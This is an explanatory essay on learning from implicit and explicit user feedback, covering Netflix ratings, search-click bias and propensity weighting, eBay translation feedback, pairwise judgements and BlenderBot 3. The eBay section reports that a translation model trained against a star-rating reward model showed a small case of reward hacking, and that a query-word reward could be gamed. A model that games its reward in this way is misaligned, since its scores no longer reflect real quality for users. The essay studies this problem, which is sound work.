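Netflix introduced five-star ratings in 2001, when it rented DVDs by post. Gibson Biddle, a former vice-president of product there, recalls in *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization* that members "binge-rated" while they waited for their discs. For years the company tracked how many new members rated at least 50 films in their first two months, which it took as a sign that they valued the recommendations. Variety reported that Netflix had at one point collected over 10 billion star ratings.

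In April 2017 Netflix replaced its stars with thumbs. Cameron Johnson, its director of product innovation, said in the company's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that tests had brought a "200% increase in ratings activity". The time saved is much too small to explain this tripling. In Sparling and Sen's survey, thumbs were about 4% quicker than stars. For the user in the earlier example, whose ratings cost 3 cents and gave 2 cents' worth of fun, a 4% cut in cost would raise the number of ratings by only about a third.

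The company's explanation is that members had misunderstood the stars. The stars next to a title were a prediction for that member alone, but many members thought they were an average of other people's ratings, and that their own ratings went into a public average as they would on a shopping or restaurant site. Members understood thumbs as a way of improving their own suggestions. In the terms of the economic model, the new buttons made the benefit of rating clearer. Biddle puts more weight on effort. In *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings*, Moore quotes him as arguing that choosing between three, four and five stars forces people "to think too much", so they move on without rating. Both explanations could be true, since the tests changed the meaning and the difficulty of the rating at the same time.

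Netflix gained information only if the extra ratings made up for the cruder scale. Using the figures from Kluver and colleagues, with the six-point scale standing in for five stars, the break-even point is

0.825 / 0.423 ≈ 1.95

Thumbs had to attract about 1.95 times as many ratings as stars to yield the same total. Accounts of the test differ on whether thumbs far exceeded that. Netflix's "200% increase" is three times as many ratings, and Liedtke (2017), in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*, also gives a factor of three. But Moore quotes Biddle as writing that thumbs "collected twice as many ratings".

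If 100 star ratings carry 82.5 bits, three times as many thumbs would carry 126.9 bits, a gain of 54%. Twice as many would carry 84.6 bits, a gain of 2.5%, which is too small to mean anything given the uncertainty in the figures. The tripling has better support, because the company announced it at the time and Biddle was writing several years later. But the claim that thumbs brought in more information depends on whether the number of ratings tripled or only doubled.

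The calculation also applies estimates of preference bits from a research dataset to Netflix's members, and nobody measured those bits for a scale of five whole stars. If Netflix's thumbs carried only 0.3 bits each, because most of them pointed the same way, the break-even point would rise to 2.75 times as many ratings, and doubling the number of ratings would have reduced the total information. The estimates for the two scales are both minimums, and one may be further below the true value than the other.

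Adding up bits also assumes that every rating provides equally new information. The company learns little from a member's hundredth thumb rating on a crime drama, but it may learn a lot from the first few by someone who never used the stars. None of the accounts separates new raters from old ones who clicked more often. In 2012, Kluver and colleagues described an experiment that nobody had yet run and that would avoid much of this guesswork. Researchers would give different users different scales, have them rate the same films twice, and compare the results.

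A deeper problem is that a person's ratings can consistently measure something other than what the company wants to know. More ratings would not solve this, and preference bits would not reveal it, because they measure only how consistent the ratings are. According to Variety, Netflix found that members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. If a member gives every documentary five stars but rarely watches one, those ratings provide plenty of preference bits but little help in predicting what the member will watch.

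Whether star ratings or viewing habits reveal a member's "real" preference depends on what the recommendations are for. Netflix wants to keep members from getting bored and cancelling, so it has an obvious reason to use what they watch. But the stars recorded what members thought was good, and some members might prefer recommendations based on that. Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice-president of product, told reporters that it had made ratings less important because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

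Five years after the change, Netflix went part of the way back to a finer scale by adding a third option, a double thumbs-up. Christine Doig-Cardet, a director of product innovation at Netflix, explained that members' feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike" (Frankel, *Netflix Adds Double Thumbs-Up to Content Recommendation Game*).

### Choosing which film to ask about

Developers can also learn more from each rating by asking about the right film. *Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis* (Pennock, Horvitz and colleagues, 2000) describes how a recommender could do this. The method assumes that a new user has the same tastes as one of the existing users, and at first it treats each of them as an equally likely match. Each rating makes some matches more likely and others less likely, with an allowance for people rating inconsistently. The system then predicts the new user's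 opinion of other films from the matches that remain likely.

Such a system can work out in advance how useful an answer would be. For each film it considers every rating the user might give, how likely each one is, and how much better the recommendations would then become. The net value of a question is

expected quality after the answer − quality now − cost of asking

The system first asks about the film whose rating would be most useful, and it stops when no further rating would justify the burden on the user. Pennock and colleagues suggest treating each request as a greater burden than the last, because users get increasingly frustrated.

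Suppose a new user is equally likely to be a horror fan or a romance fan, and the system can make one recommendation. If it guesses now, it has a 50% chance of being right. Asking about a film that everybody loves would not change that. Suppose 90% of horror fans like a certain cult horror film, but only 10% of romance fans do. An answer about that film would raise the chance of a correct guess to 90%, but only a quarter of users have seen it, so the expected gain from asking is 0.25 × 40, or 10 percentage points. For a famous horror film, the split is 80% to 20%, but four-fifths of users have seen it. The expected gain is 0.8 × 30, or 24 points, so the system should ask about the famous film.

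After the user answers, the system has an 80% chance of guessing correctly. Asking about the cult film too would raise this to 90% if the user had seen it, but the user may not have, so the expected gain is only 2.5 percentage points. If the annoyance of a second question is equivalent to losing 5 points, the system should not ask it.

Pennock and colleagues' results on existing film ratings suggest how soon further questions stop being worthwhile, although they did not test this scheme on users. On a scale from 0 to 5, their method's predictions were off by an average of 1.04 points given two of a user's ratings and 0.99 given ten. Users had rated about 46 films on average, and using all but one of a user's ratings reduced the error only to 0.97. The gains from extra ratings were larger for an older method they also tested, so the right number of questions depends on the algorithm.

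Chen and colleagues explain that rating a popular film that divides opinion does most to improve a user's own profile, while rating a rare film does more to improve other people's recommendations. A system that chooses films only for the user's benefit will therefore leave the rare ones without ratings. People are quickest to rate films they love or hate, and those ratings often reveal the most about their tastes. Sparling and Sen therefore suggest that a system that could predict which films a user feels strongly about would learn more, and faster.

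When the system chooses which films to ask users to rate, the ratings are unrepresentative because it collects more of them for some films than others. But the developer knows how the system chose the films and can adjust for the bias, which is harder when users decide what to rate.

Biddle writes that Netflix now needs only a few titles a member likes to set up a new profile. After that, according to its help pages, Netflix also learns from which titles members start and whether they finish them, so members provide information without rating anything.

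## Search clicks: reading choices that cost the user nothing

Search engines also learn from users without asking them for feedback. When someone clicks on a result to read it, the engine logs the click. A US court opinion quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* calls such records "the raw material that Google uses to improve search services" and mentions that Google trains one of its systems, Navboost, on 13 months of them. Rivals want these records too, and Southern (2026), in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, reports that EU rules now require Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines and with chatbots that search the web.

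A click is harder to interpret, because the user chose from a list that the engine had ranked, after reading a short summary and perhaps without looking at the alternatives.

### Watching people search

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) studied what people look at before they click by tracking students' eye movements while they used Google. Each student had the same ten tasks, such as finding out where New York's tallest mountain is or finding the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. The first phase had 34 students and the second had 22, with usable eye-tracking recordings for 29 and 16 of them. In the second phase, software between the students and Google rearranged some of the results without any of the students suspecting it. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and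 a third saw the whole page in reverse order.

When the results were reversed, the average position of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The students were therefore responding to the content of the results as well as their position. But the average moved only a quarter of the way to 8.3, which is about where it would have been on a page of ten results if they had kept clicking the same pages.

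Part of the reason is a bias towards results at the top. Students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. This could be only because Google puts the better result first, so the researchers asked judges to compare the summaries. Among the cases in the normal and swapped groups where a student clicked exactly one of the top two, students chose the upper one 20 times out of 24 when the judges rated the two equally, and 15 times out of 24 even when the judges preferred the lower one.

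Joachims and colleagues called this "trust bias" because students seemed to rely on Google to put the best result first. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer account of the study by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, presents trust as a conjecture. Haste may also play a part. In the first phase, students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first.

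Clicks also depend on the quality of the surrounding results. The judges ranked the summaries from best to worst. Excluding clicks below fifth place, the summaries that students clicked had an average rank of 2.67 in the normal and swapped groups and 3.27 in the reversed group, so students chose worse results when the top of the page was worse. A click is therefore poor evidence that a page is good, because the page may only have been the least bad option the student saw.

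### What the user skipped

A click is better evidence that a user preferred one result to another than that the result was good in itself. People mostly read down from the top, and before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time. Someone who clicks the third result has therefore probably seen the second and passed it over, even though people tend to favor higher results. The overall quality of the results page doesn't distort the comparison much either, because both results were on it.

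Suppose a search for New York's tallest mountain returns seven results, and the user clicks the first, third and fifth. The rule "clicked beats skipped above" ranks each clicked result over every unclicked result above it, which gives three preferences: 3 beats 2, 5 beats 2, and 5 beats 4. It gives no preferences involving result 1, which had nothing above it, or results 6 and 7, which the user may not have seen. A developer can train on these pairs with the same formula that turns people's choices between two chatbot answers into scores.

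Joachims and colleagues tested five such rules by checking how often the resulting preferences matched those of the judges. The examples in the table assume that the user clicked result 3, then 1, then 5.

| Rule | Preferences in the example | Preferences per query | Agreement on summaries, first phase | Agreement on summaries, second phase | Agreement on full pages, second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
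| Clicked beats skipped above | 3>2, 5>2, 5>4 | 1.37 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Last clicked beats skipped above | 5>2, 5>4 | 1.18 | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Later click beats earlier click | 1>3, 5>3, 5>1 | 0.20 | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Clicked beats skipped just above | 3>2, 5>4 | 0.37 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Clicked beats unclicked just below | 1>2, 3>4, 5>6 | 0.68 | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
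| One judge against another | – | – | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

In the second phase, "clicked beats skipped above" agreed with the judges about as often as they agreed with one another on summaries. Its accuracy was also 83% in the reversed group, so it does not depend on Google's order being good. It did somewhat worse when the judges read the full pages, since users click before they have read the page and a summary can mislead them. (eBay, discussed next, could use clicks closer to a purchase.)

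The rule comparing a clicked result with the one just below it was the most accurate in the first phase, but its accuracy overstates how much the clicks reveal. Because Google's order is usually right, the rule would be 62.4% accurate even if users blindly clicked the top result every time. It also can only confirm the existing order, so an engine can't use it to improve its ranking.

The "clicked beats skipped above" rule has the opposite defect, because every preference it yields contradicts the existing order. In the example, an engine could satisfy all three preferences by reversing the list, and learning algorithms trained on such preferences tend to do this unless developers add a safeguard.

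About 40% of queries in the second phase got no click at all. When a student abandoned one set of results, rephrased the query and then clicked something, the researchers inferred that the clicked result was better than the top two in the abandoned set. These inferences agreed with the judges 84% of the time. A rephrased query can also teach a search engine things that a single query cannot. For example, a user who finds nothing useful with "oed" and then tries "oxford english dictionary" shows what "oed" meant. For Cobot, a user's silence could mean contentment or boredom, but a searcher who clicks nothing and tries again is fairly clearly dissatisfied with the first results.

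The participants were young, experienced searchers using one search engine, and the second phase was small. Its combined figures for the five rules on summaries have margins of error of 4 to 14 percentage points.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

The rule "clicked beats skipped above" discards many clicks, including every click on the top result. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, keep all the clicks and correct for position instead. They assume that a user clicks a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and that the chance of looking depends only on its position:

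P(click at position k) = p_k × P(relevant)

Here p_k is the chance that a user looks at position k, known as the propensity. If only a tenth of users look at a position, each click there stands for about ten users who would have clicked if they had looked. Inverse-propensity weighting therefore divides each click by p_k. To evaluate a new ranking S from n logged searches, the researchers calculate

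loss(S) = (1/n) Σ rank_S(y) / p_k

The sum runs over all clicks, rank_S(y) is the position that S would give the clicked page y, and k is the page's position when the user clicked it. A lower loss means that S puts relevant pages nearer the top. The formula uses only clicked results, so nobody has to decide what a missing click means.

Suppose 1,000 people make the same search. Everyone looks at page A, in first place, and 30% find it relevant, so it gets 300 clicks. Page B, in tenth place, would be relevant to 60%, but only 10% look at it, so it gets 60 clicks. Each possible order is scored by multiplying each page's clicks by its position and adding the results, and the lower total is better. With raw clicks, the total is 300 × 1 + 60 × 2 = 420 with A first and 60 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 660 with B first, so A is ranked first. Weighting counts B's 60 clicks as 600, because only one in ten people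 looked at it. The totals become 1,500 with A first and 1,200 with B first, so B is correctly ranked first.

The researchers estimated the propensities on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. If an article gets a quarter as many clicks in eighth place as at the top, then p_8 is about a quarter of p_1. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which ranking scores best. The swap measures the whole effect of position on clicking, so if trust in the engine raises clicks on good and bad results by the same factor, dividing by the propensities removes that effect too.

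They then trained a weighted ranking method on about 7,200 clicks. To compare it with another method, they mixed the two rankings into one list and counted which ranking's results people clicked more. The weighted method beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Against the same method without weights, it won on 95 and lost on 60, with 102 ties. In simulations, the weighted method kept improving with more clicks, but the unweighted method gained nothing from five times as many because its error came mostly from bias.

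The correction can do harm if the propensities are wrong. Suppose that 10% of people look at tenth place but the developer believes it is 5%. A page there that only 20% of people find relevant gets 20 clicks, which the method counts as 400, so the page overtakes page A, which has 300. Overestimating is safer. If the developer believed that 20% of people look at tenth place, the 20 clicks would count as 100, and the method would correct for only part of the bias. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues also found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable, while underestimating them could be harmful.

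Very small propensities make weighted counts vary widely, even when the propensities are exactly right. If 60% of people would find a page relevant but only one in a thousand looks at it, its weighted count over 1,000 searches should be 600. But there is a 55% chance that nobody clicks it, which gives a count of zero, and a single click gives 1,000. With little data, this variation made the weighted method worse than the unweighted one. The usual remedy is to set a minimum propensity, say 0.1, so that no click counts more than ten times. This makes the estimates steadier but undervalues pages that few people see.

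Many companies skip the swaps and use a model to estimate both position effects and relevance from ordinary logs. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* when this fails. If a page always appears in tenth place and 6% of users click it, perhaps 10% of users look at it and 60% of those find it relevant, or 60% look and 10% of those find it relevant. The clicks fit both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires showing the same page, or at least similar pages, in different positions.

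A larger test gave a less encouraging result than the one on scientific articles. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained most of their models on 1.8 million search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Correcting for position made the models better at predicting clicks but did not consistently improve their rankings as judged by experts. A standard word-matching formula, not trained on clicks, ranked pages better than any of the click-trained models. One possible reason is that the experts rated many obscure pages unlike those in the click logs. Another is that users and experts want different things. The test on scientific articles could not have revealed such a disagreement because it counted clicks as success.

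### Answers nobody copied

A chatbot user usually sees one answer, so there is no skipped result to compare it with. Wang and colleagues therefore adapt the idea behind propensities, replacing the user's chance of looking at a result with their tendency to act on an answer they like. But their method, ImplicitRM, also learns from answers that nobody copied.

An uncopied answer could belong to any of three groups: liked by a user who was not disposed to act, disliked by a user who would have copied a good answer, or disliked by a user who would not have acted anyway. If l is the estimated chance of liking and a is the estimated chance of being disposed to act, then

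P(liked, given no copy) = l(1 − a) / (1 − la)

In the earlier example of casual replies, where l is 0.7 and a is 0.2, this gives 65%. ImplicitRM then trains on the uncopied reply as 0.65 of a good example and 0.35 of a bad one. It splits the reply in a similar way to update its estimate of a, recalculates the groups, and repeats. Small networks estimate l and a from a language model's representation of the request and the reply.

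Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of rated answers. They hid the ratings and simulated which answers users would copy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method's predictions explained.

| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (harmfulness) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
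| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse-propensity weighting did badly here because the version tested still treated uncopied answers as bad. Most of ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest method comes from dropping that assumption, and other methods that drop it perform almost as well. The advantage is largest when users rarely copy the answers they like. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than the simplest method's when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and 0.10 higher when they copied 90%.

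The researchers also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train chatbots, and had another language model judge whether the chatbots' replies to harmful requests were safe. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, one 7-billion-parameter model had a safety score of 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best competing reward model and 0.84 with the simplest one.

The method recovered hidden ratings in simulation, but real copying could be much harder to interpret. The simulated chance of copying an answer depended on its rating, and the researchers hid or revealed copies at random to reach the rate they wanted. The simulation did not make users more likely to copy factual answers than casual replies, although that difference is a main reason for the method. The safety test is even further from real use, since people have little reason to copy a refusal.

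Chatbots also face a harder form of Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke's problem. If users copy 14% of casual replies, they may like 70% and copy a fifth of those, or like 20% and copy 70% of those. ImplicitRM's equations treat the chance of liking a reply and the chance of copying a liked one symmetrically, so swapping the two estimates leaves every predicted copy rate unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct, but copies alone cannot establish that they are. A chatbot can't change a user's disposition to copy by a known amount, as a search engine can move a page to another position. Asking a small random sample of users whether they liked the answer would help to tell the two explanations apart, though it would require some explicit feedback.

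## eBay translations: star ratings that failed and search behaviour that worked

eBay collected both explicit and implicit feedback on a single task, translating English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers could rate the translations with stars, and their searches recorded which Spanish words they used for the things they wanted. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg University and eBay, was an early attempt to train a neural text generator on the reactions of real users, where previous work had simulated them.

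### Stars for product titles

A shopper who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and five stars, with the instruction "rate this translation". The log held 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars.

To check these ratings, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05), but the experts also agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.12). This version of kappa exaggerates their disagreement because it treats a difference of one star the same as a difference of four.

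Noise in the experts' ratings cannot fully explain the missing correlation. Suppose, as a rough guide, that any two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.12. The reliability of an average of three experts is then

3 × 0.12 / (1 + 2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.29

If users had judged quality perfectly, their ratings would have had a correlation of √0.29, or about 0.54, with that average. So their actual ratings must also have been very noisy, or have measured something other than quality.

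Three other experts had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. By majority vote they endorsed 42.3%, and they agreed with one another much better (a kappa of 0.45). They tended to endorse high ratings and reject low ones. Because the researchers balanced the sample, it probably contained a higher share of low ratings than the full log, so the experts might have endorsed more of the full log. That would be little help for training, since developers need low ratings to learn which translations to avoid.

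The experts were not always right either. One title listed beans in three colours as "YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP", and the translation moved "King" from the purple beans to the green ones. Users gave the translation one star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average, and the second group of experts called the users' rating incorrect. But a gardener looking for Purple King beans would probably agree with the users.

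Shoppers had no instructions on what the stars meant. The researchers suggest that some may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience of buying it, and others may have given false ratings on purpose. Shoppers who did rate the translation may have judged its fluency rather than its accuracy. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) found that 89 lay users lost much more trust in a translation system after seeing a clumsy translation than after seeing a fluent but misleading one, even though they also saw a correct human translation each time. Accuracy is hard to judge without knowing both languages. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether Spanish translations of Covid guidance were safe to share, and found that they recognised good translations better than bad ones. Many eBay shoppers,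 by contrast, would have read Spanish well but English poorly.

### Training on the stars

The researchers started with a translation model trained on 2.7 million general sentence pairs and no product titles. They measured its progress with BLEU and TER. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation, so higher is better. TER is roughly the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the model's translation into the human one, so lower is better.

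The researchers trained on stored logs rather than live feedback, which let them test each new model before any shopper saw its output. But eBay's system had always shown the translation it ranked most likely, so the logs contained no alternative translations of a title to learn from.

One method, reweighting, uses the ratings directly. It trains the new model to increase the total of r × p over the log, where r is a translation's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and p is the probability that the new model gives it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) explains that this can teach the model to produce poor translations more often. Suppose a good translation is rated 1, a poor one is rated 0.25, and the model gives each a probability of 0.2. The total is 0.25, and doubling the probability of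 the poor translation raises it to 0.3. The remedy is to divide each probability by the sum of the probabilities in the batch. If these two translations make up the batch, the total starts at 0.625 and falls to 0.5 when the poor translation becomes twice as likely.

A second method adds a reward model trained on the stars. A third uses the ratings only to select titles with five stars, and treats their translations as correct. The new model learns to imitate these translations. It also generates five translations of each title, and training makes the ones closest to the selected translation more likely.

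| Training | BLEU | TER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Reweighting by stars | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Reweighting by randomly shuffled stars | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Reweighting with a reward model for stars | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Imitating five-star translations | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |

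Shuffling the stars among the translations made no difference to BLEU, so reweighting had extracted nothing useful from them. The algorithm could learn from better ratings. When the researchers replaced the stars with artificial ratings, computed by comparing the translations with human translations, reweighting raised BLEU to 30.19, and adding a reward model raised it to 31.11.

Keeping the five-star translations worked about as well as selecting translations at random, even though only 55% of the randomly selected titles had five stars. The differences in BLEU among the last three rows are not statistically significant. The new model improved because it was copying eBay's existing system, which was already much better at translating product titles, and the star ratings produced no measurable further gain.

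The reward model for star ratings was also easy to exploit. Training against it led to a small case of reward hacking, in which the predicted rating rose from about 54 to 55 out of 100 while the translations got no better. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, tested the model on damaged translations. Putting the words in random order reduced BLEU to 4.87 but lowered the predicted rating by only 0.6 points. Even for an empty translation, the model predicted a rating of 28.89. eBay has since removed the star ratings.

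### The shopper's own words

When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a product, eBay logged the query, the title and the title's translation. The researchers discarded searches that were the same in both languages, and those where the title contained almost none of the words in the translated query. This left 164,065 searches, 15% of the original log.

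They assumed that shoppers would be happy with titles that used their own words. The reward for a translation is therefore

query words that appear in the translated title / words in the query

One shopper typed "candado bicicleta", which eBay translated as "bicycle lock". The shopper clicked on an item whose English title included "New Bicycle Vibration Code Moped Lock" and "Sound Lock". In the Spanish title, "lock" became "bloqueo" (blocking) in one place and "cerradura" (a door lock) in another. The title contained only one of the two search words, "bicicleta", so its reward was 1/2. If it had also contained "candado", it would have had a reward of 1.

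Typing a query takes no extra effort from shoppers, and they have a good reason to choose the right words because they want to find the product. The developer can calculate the reward for any translation of the title, including ones that nobody saw, which gets around the main limitation of bandit feedback. Because the developer can reward individual words, training can encourage "candado" without also encouraging the mistakes around it. The click is used only to confirm that the title was relevant to the search, so shoppers' tendency to click on top results does less harm here than when clicks are used to rank pages.

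The reward would be easy to exploit on its own, because a "translation" consisting only of the query would receive the maximum score. The researchers therefore also trained the system to imitate the logged translations.

| Training on clicked titles | BLEU | TER | Query words in title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 28.38 | 57.58 | 46.0% |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.2% |
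| Imitation plus reward for query words | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.1% |

The search data worked better than the stars, but most of the improvement came from imitation alone, which provided 6.01 of the 6.14 BLEU points gained. The query reward added the other 0.13, a statistically significant but tiny gain, and reduced TER by about one point. Its clearest effect was to raise the share of query words in the title above the 65.3% achieved by eBay's own system. But the model was trained to increase that share, and the researchers did not test whether shoppers found the new titles more helpful or bought more.

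Individual translations show what the model learned. For a drill attachment, it switched from "adjuntos", which suggests email attachments, to "accesorio". For a set of make-up brushes, it used the shoppers' word "brochas". eBay's system had correctly translated "foundation" in the same title as "base", but the model used "fundación", which means a charitable foundation, and no word in the query could have corrected the error.

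### Five points or a choice of two

The star ratings could have failed because of the shoppers, the product titles or the rating scale. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler removed the first two possible causes by asking students fluent in German and English to judge translated sentences from TED talks. One group rated 800 translations on a five-point scale. Another group saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each pair or "no preference". Some items appeared twice to test whether each person judged them consistently. Agreement is measured on the same kind of scale as kappa.

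| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of raters | 16 | 14 |
| Agreement with own earlier judgements | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, adjusted for each rater's habits | 0.28 | – |
| The same, most consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Ease, according to raters (10 = very easy) | 4.8 | 5.69 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
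| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Raters found choosing between two translations slightly easier than scoring one on a five-point scale, but they did not agree with each other more. Those using the scale struggled to weigh one kind of error against another, while those comparing pairs struggled when both translations were similar or equally bad. One advantage of the five-point ratings was that the researchers could correct for strict or generous raters by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of their scores. They could not have done this with the eBay ratings, because eBay supplied only the average for each title.

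The reward model also learned more from the ratings, although both correlations are low. About 80% of its training examples came from a separate set of 90,000 automatic scores based on human translations, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred ratings are enough to train a translation system. Without a run on those scores alone, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the students' ratings.

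Professionals do not agree much better. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time. Their agreement about which of two translations was better was only 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. Choosing between the two side by side raised agreement to 0.24 for both language pairs and cost about a third less. Marking errors in both side by side raised it to 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German. The study deliberately compared systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder. Even a professional's rating is therefore a noisy standard for judging users.

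Developers of language models still mostly use pairwise choices, which show which answer is better but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare an answer that corrects a spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved version in both cases, so the choices make the two improvements look equally important. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the model people would most prefer. They propose asking people how much they would pay for the better answer, which took their five labellers roughly 6–10% longer. This helps with paid raters, but shoppers who skip star ratings are unlikely to say how much they would pay.

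### Beyond product titles

Later work at Meta suggests that comparing similar texts matters more than whether the feedback is explicit. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used the click rates of past advertisements (the share of viewers who clicked) to train a model to write new ones. An attractive photograph can bring clicks to a badly written advertisement, just as it might have raised the star rating of a bad translation on eBay. The researchers therefore compared different texts for the same advertisement, with the same picture and target audience. A reward model trained on these pairs ranked similar texts better than one trained directly on click rates, the reverse of the result with the students. In a ten-week A/B test with about 35,000 advertisers, those using the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view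 than those using a model trained only to imitate good examples. The new model still needed a length penalty because it tended to write too much.

eBay could have run a similar comparison by showing different shoppers different translations of the same title. Each product would then have had the same photograph and price whichever translation a shopper rated, although some shoppers would have seen worse titles.

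The query reward is harder to transfer. It works because a product title is mostly a list of keywords, and the shopper's query contains some of the right ones. *Enhancing E-commerce Product Title Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* (2024) explains that such titles are short and often need specialised product vocabulary, which shoppers supply when they search. A chatbot's user also types words that describe what they want, but a reply that repeats the words "why won't my bicycle lock open" doesn't help the user open the lock. Today's language models can also translate far more words than eBay's starting model could, so they would probably gain less from being taught individual terms such as "candado" for a bicycle lock.

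The checks that revealed the problem with the star ratings can be used on any system. A developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or on which answers users copy, can shuffle the feedback and train again, or replace the best-rated examples with a random selection of the same size. If the results are just as good, the improvement did not come from the users' judgements.

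## Volunteers who test chatbots: BlenderBot 3 and Chatbot Arena

eBay's shoppers came to buy things, and rating a translation did little for them. Other developers have put chatbots on public websites whose visitors know that they are testing them. Meta did this in August 2022 with BlenderBot 3, and researchers at UC Berkeley followed in 2023 with Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from rival models. Such visitors have more reason to give feedback than shoppers do, but some come to provoke the chatbot, and many have no real use for its answers.

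### Thumbs, reasons and an apology

BlenderBot 3 could chat about any subject, search the internet and remember what users had told it. Meta opened it to adults in the United States who accepted terms allowing the release of conversations for research (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Users shared their conversations in anonymised form unless they unticked a box on the chat page. This is clearer consent than someone gives by copying an email a chatbot wrote, although it depends on people reading the terms and noticing the box.

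Every message from BlenderBot had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A thumbs-down opened a list of five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. BlenderBot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Giving a reason takes the user another click, but the developer learns what to fix. In a companion experiment, crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) gave feedback to an earlier BlenderBot and rated 33.2% of its responses good. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised this to 37.8%. Training on corrections to whichever step had failed, such as a badly chosen search query, raised it to 42.0%, and combining the two methods raised it to 47.0%. Shuster and colleagues worried that asking the public for such detailed feedback would put people off.

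In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first three and a half months. They found that 31% of users gave feedback at least once and 19% of conversations included feedback. Users reacted to about 4% of BlenderBot's messages, giving roughly as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down. That is several times the rate at which each person in Cobot's chat room reacted to Cobot's actions.

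To find out what the thumbs were worth, the researchers had crowdworkers judge samples of the same messages, with three people voting on each.

| User's feedback | Messages | Share that crowdworkers called good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
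| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

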